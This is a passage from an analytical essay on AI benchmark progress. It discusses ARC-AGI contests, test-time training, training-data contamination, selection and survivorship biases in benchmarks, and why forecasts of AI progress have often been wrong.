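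The 2026 figures fit the attention explanation better. About 2.4 times as many teams entered the ARC-AGI-2 contest as in 2025, and the best score rose from 24% to 91%. But the 2026 entrants also started with much better models. The freely available Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% with no help from contestants, far above 2025's winning score, though it was not held to the contest's time limit.

#### Methods that needed newer models

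Several of the best systems of 2024 could not have existed much earlier. Greenblatt's method required a model that could write usable Python programs. The ARChitects started from an Nvidia language model with eight billion parameters, and Guillermo Barbadillo, who came second, started from a small Qwen model. Both models came out that year.

But MindsAI, which had the highest contest score, started from a T5 model made by the software company Salesforce. The T5 design dates from 2019, although Salesforce's versions came later. All three teams used test-time training. According to Chollet and colleagues, no language model that predicted the answer grid directly had scored above 11% without it, while the ARChitects scored 53.5% with it.

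That is good evidence for the importance of ideas. Cole and Osman introduced the method to ARC in 2023, when the prize was still $100,000, so it did not come from the million-dollar contest, though the contest helped it spread. MindsAI kept its 2024 program private, but its results inspired other teams to develop their own versions, and the rules required the winners to publish their programs.

#### Models with no known ARC training

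The best evidence that better models matter comes from systems that nobody is known to have prepared for the test. The released o3, which OpenAI said it had not trained directly on ARC, scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o. Larger models alone had not achieved this, since the best ARC scores were still around 34% after the 10,000-fold growth that Chollet and colleagues describe. The improvement came from training models to reason at length, a method OpenAI had developed for many kinds of problems.

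However, "no known ARC training" is a weak guarantee, because the ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers trained their reasoning models on many ARC-like puzzles. If o3 was trained this way, attention to ARC could have contributed to its score through the training data, since the more people work on ARC, the more puzzles, programs and explanations they put online. Separating the effect of attention from that of reasoning training would require giving a model modern reasoning training on data from before ARC became popular.

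Attention still seems unlikely to be the main explanation for the rise from about 50% to 87.5%, since the system that scored 87.5% came from a general research programme at OpenAI. Attention may explain why OpenAI included 300 ARC puzzles in the training data and chose to present the system's result on ARC. The Winograd schemas were also solved after their sponsor had withdrawn the prize, when researchers applied language models that had improved for other reasons.

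### Which questions testers keep

Testers often write more questions than they need and keep the ones that current models fail. Humanity's Last Exam did this explicitly. Selecting questions this way makes models look worse at launch than they are, so later progress looks faster than it is.

Suppose a model has no chance on 600 of 1,000 questions and gets each of the other 400 right half the time. The testers ask each question once and discard the 200 or so that the model answers correctly. Its score on the remaining 800 is zero. If they ask the same model those questions again, it will get about 100 right, or 12.5%. A chart would show a jump even though the model has not changed. A different model of equal ability could do better still, because the testers kept only questions that the first model got wrong.

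Task selection can also raise the human score. For ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, the organisers designed tasks to defeat brute-force search or random play, then kept only those that at least two people had solved. Both choices are reasonable, because a test is useless if nobody can solve it or if any program can pass it. But they make the gap between people and machines at launch wider than it would be on tasks chosen without regard to who can solve them.

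### Which benchmarks people remember

Benchmarks that are solved quickly get little attention afterwards. If 100 hard benchmarks came out in the same year, and half of the unsolved ones were solved each year, about three would be left after five years. Those three would become famous as the tests that machines can't pass, and a history based on them would suggest that hard benchmarks last at least five years, even though half of the 100 lasted a year or less.

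The Winograd schemas and ARC-AGI-1 are famous largely because they lasted, so their lifetimes are poor evidence of how long a typical benchmark from the 2010s went unsolved. Tier 4, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3 were well known from the start, before anyone knew how long they would last. The table at the start of this section compares these two groups, which makes lifetimes appear to shrink faster than they have.

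Comparing the three versions of ARC avoids some of this problem, because the later ones were sure to get attention however long they lasted. They were still solved much sooner than the first, even though their designers had made them harder. That is reasonable evidence that lifetimes have become shorter, although the comparison includes only three tests, and the first got little attention for a long time.

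### What forecasters got wrong

Most of the best-known benchmark forecasts underestimated progress, including the MATH forecasts, Sakaguchi and colleagues' estimate of how many training questions models would need to match people on WinoGrande, and Epoch AI's suggestion that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

In each case, the forecasters had too little evidence about the methods that would matter. A simple projection from ARC scores, for example, would have been badly wrong. The best private score rose from 20% in 2020 to 33% at the start of 2024, or a little over three points a year. At that rate, a system would have reached 85% in about 2040. This projection could not have accounted for o3-preview, because the reasoning methods behind it had not yet affected the scores.

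Some expectations were too high. The organisers of the 2016 Winograd contest planned a second round for programs that scored 90% in the first, but the best program scored 58%. OpenAI's o3-preview scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but this was a poor guide to how the company's next models would do on similar puzzles. The released o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet had expected a low score.

Other forecasts were about right. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching 85% on the first two versions of ARC was mainly an engineering problem, and four contest teams reached that score on ARC-AGI-2 before the end of the year. Forecasts like this get less publicity than a prediction of decades that fails within months, so the well-known examples probably make forecasters look worse than they are. Those failed predictions still suggest that a long period of slow progress on a benchmark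 is poor evidence that the next few years will be slow too.
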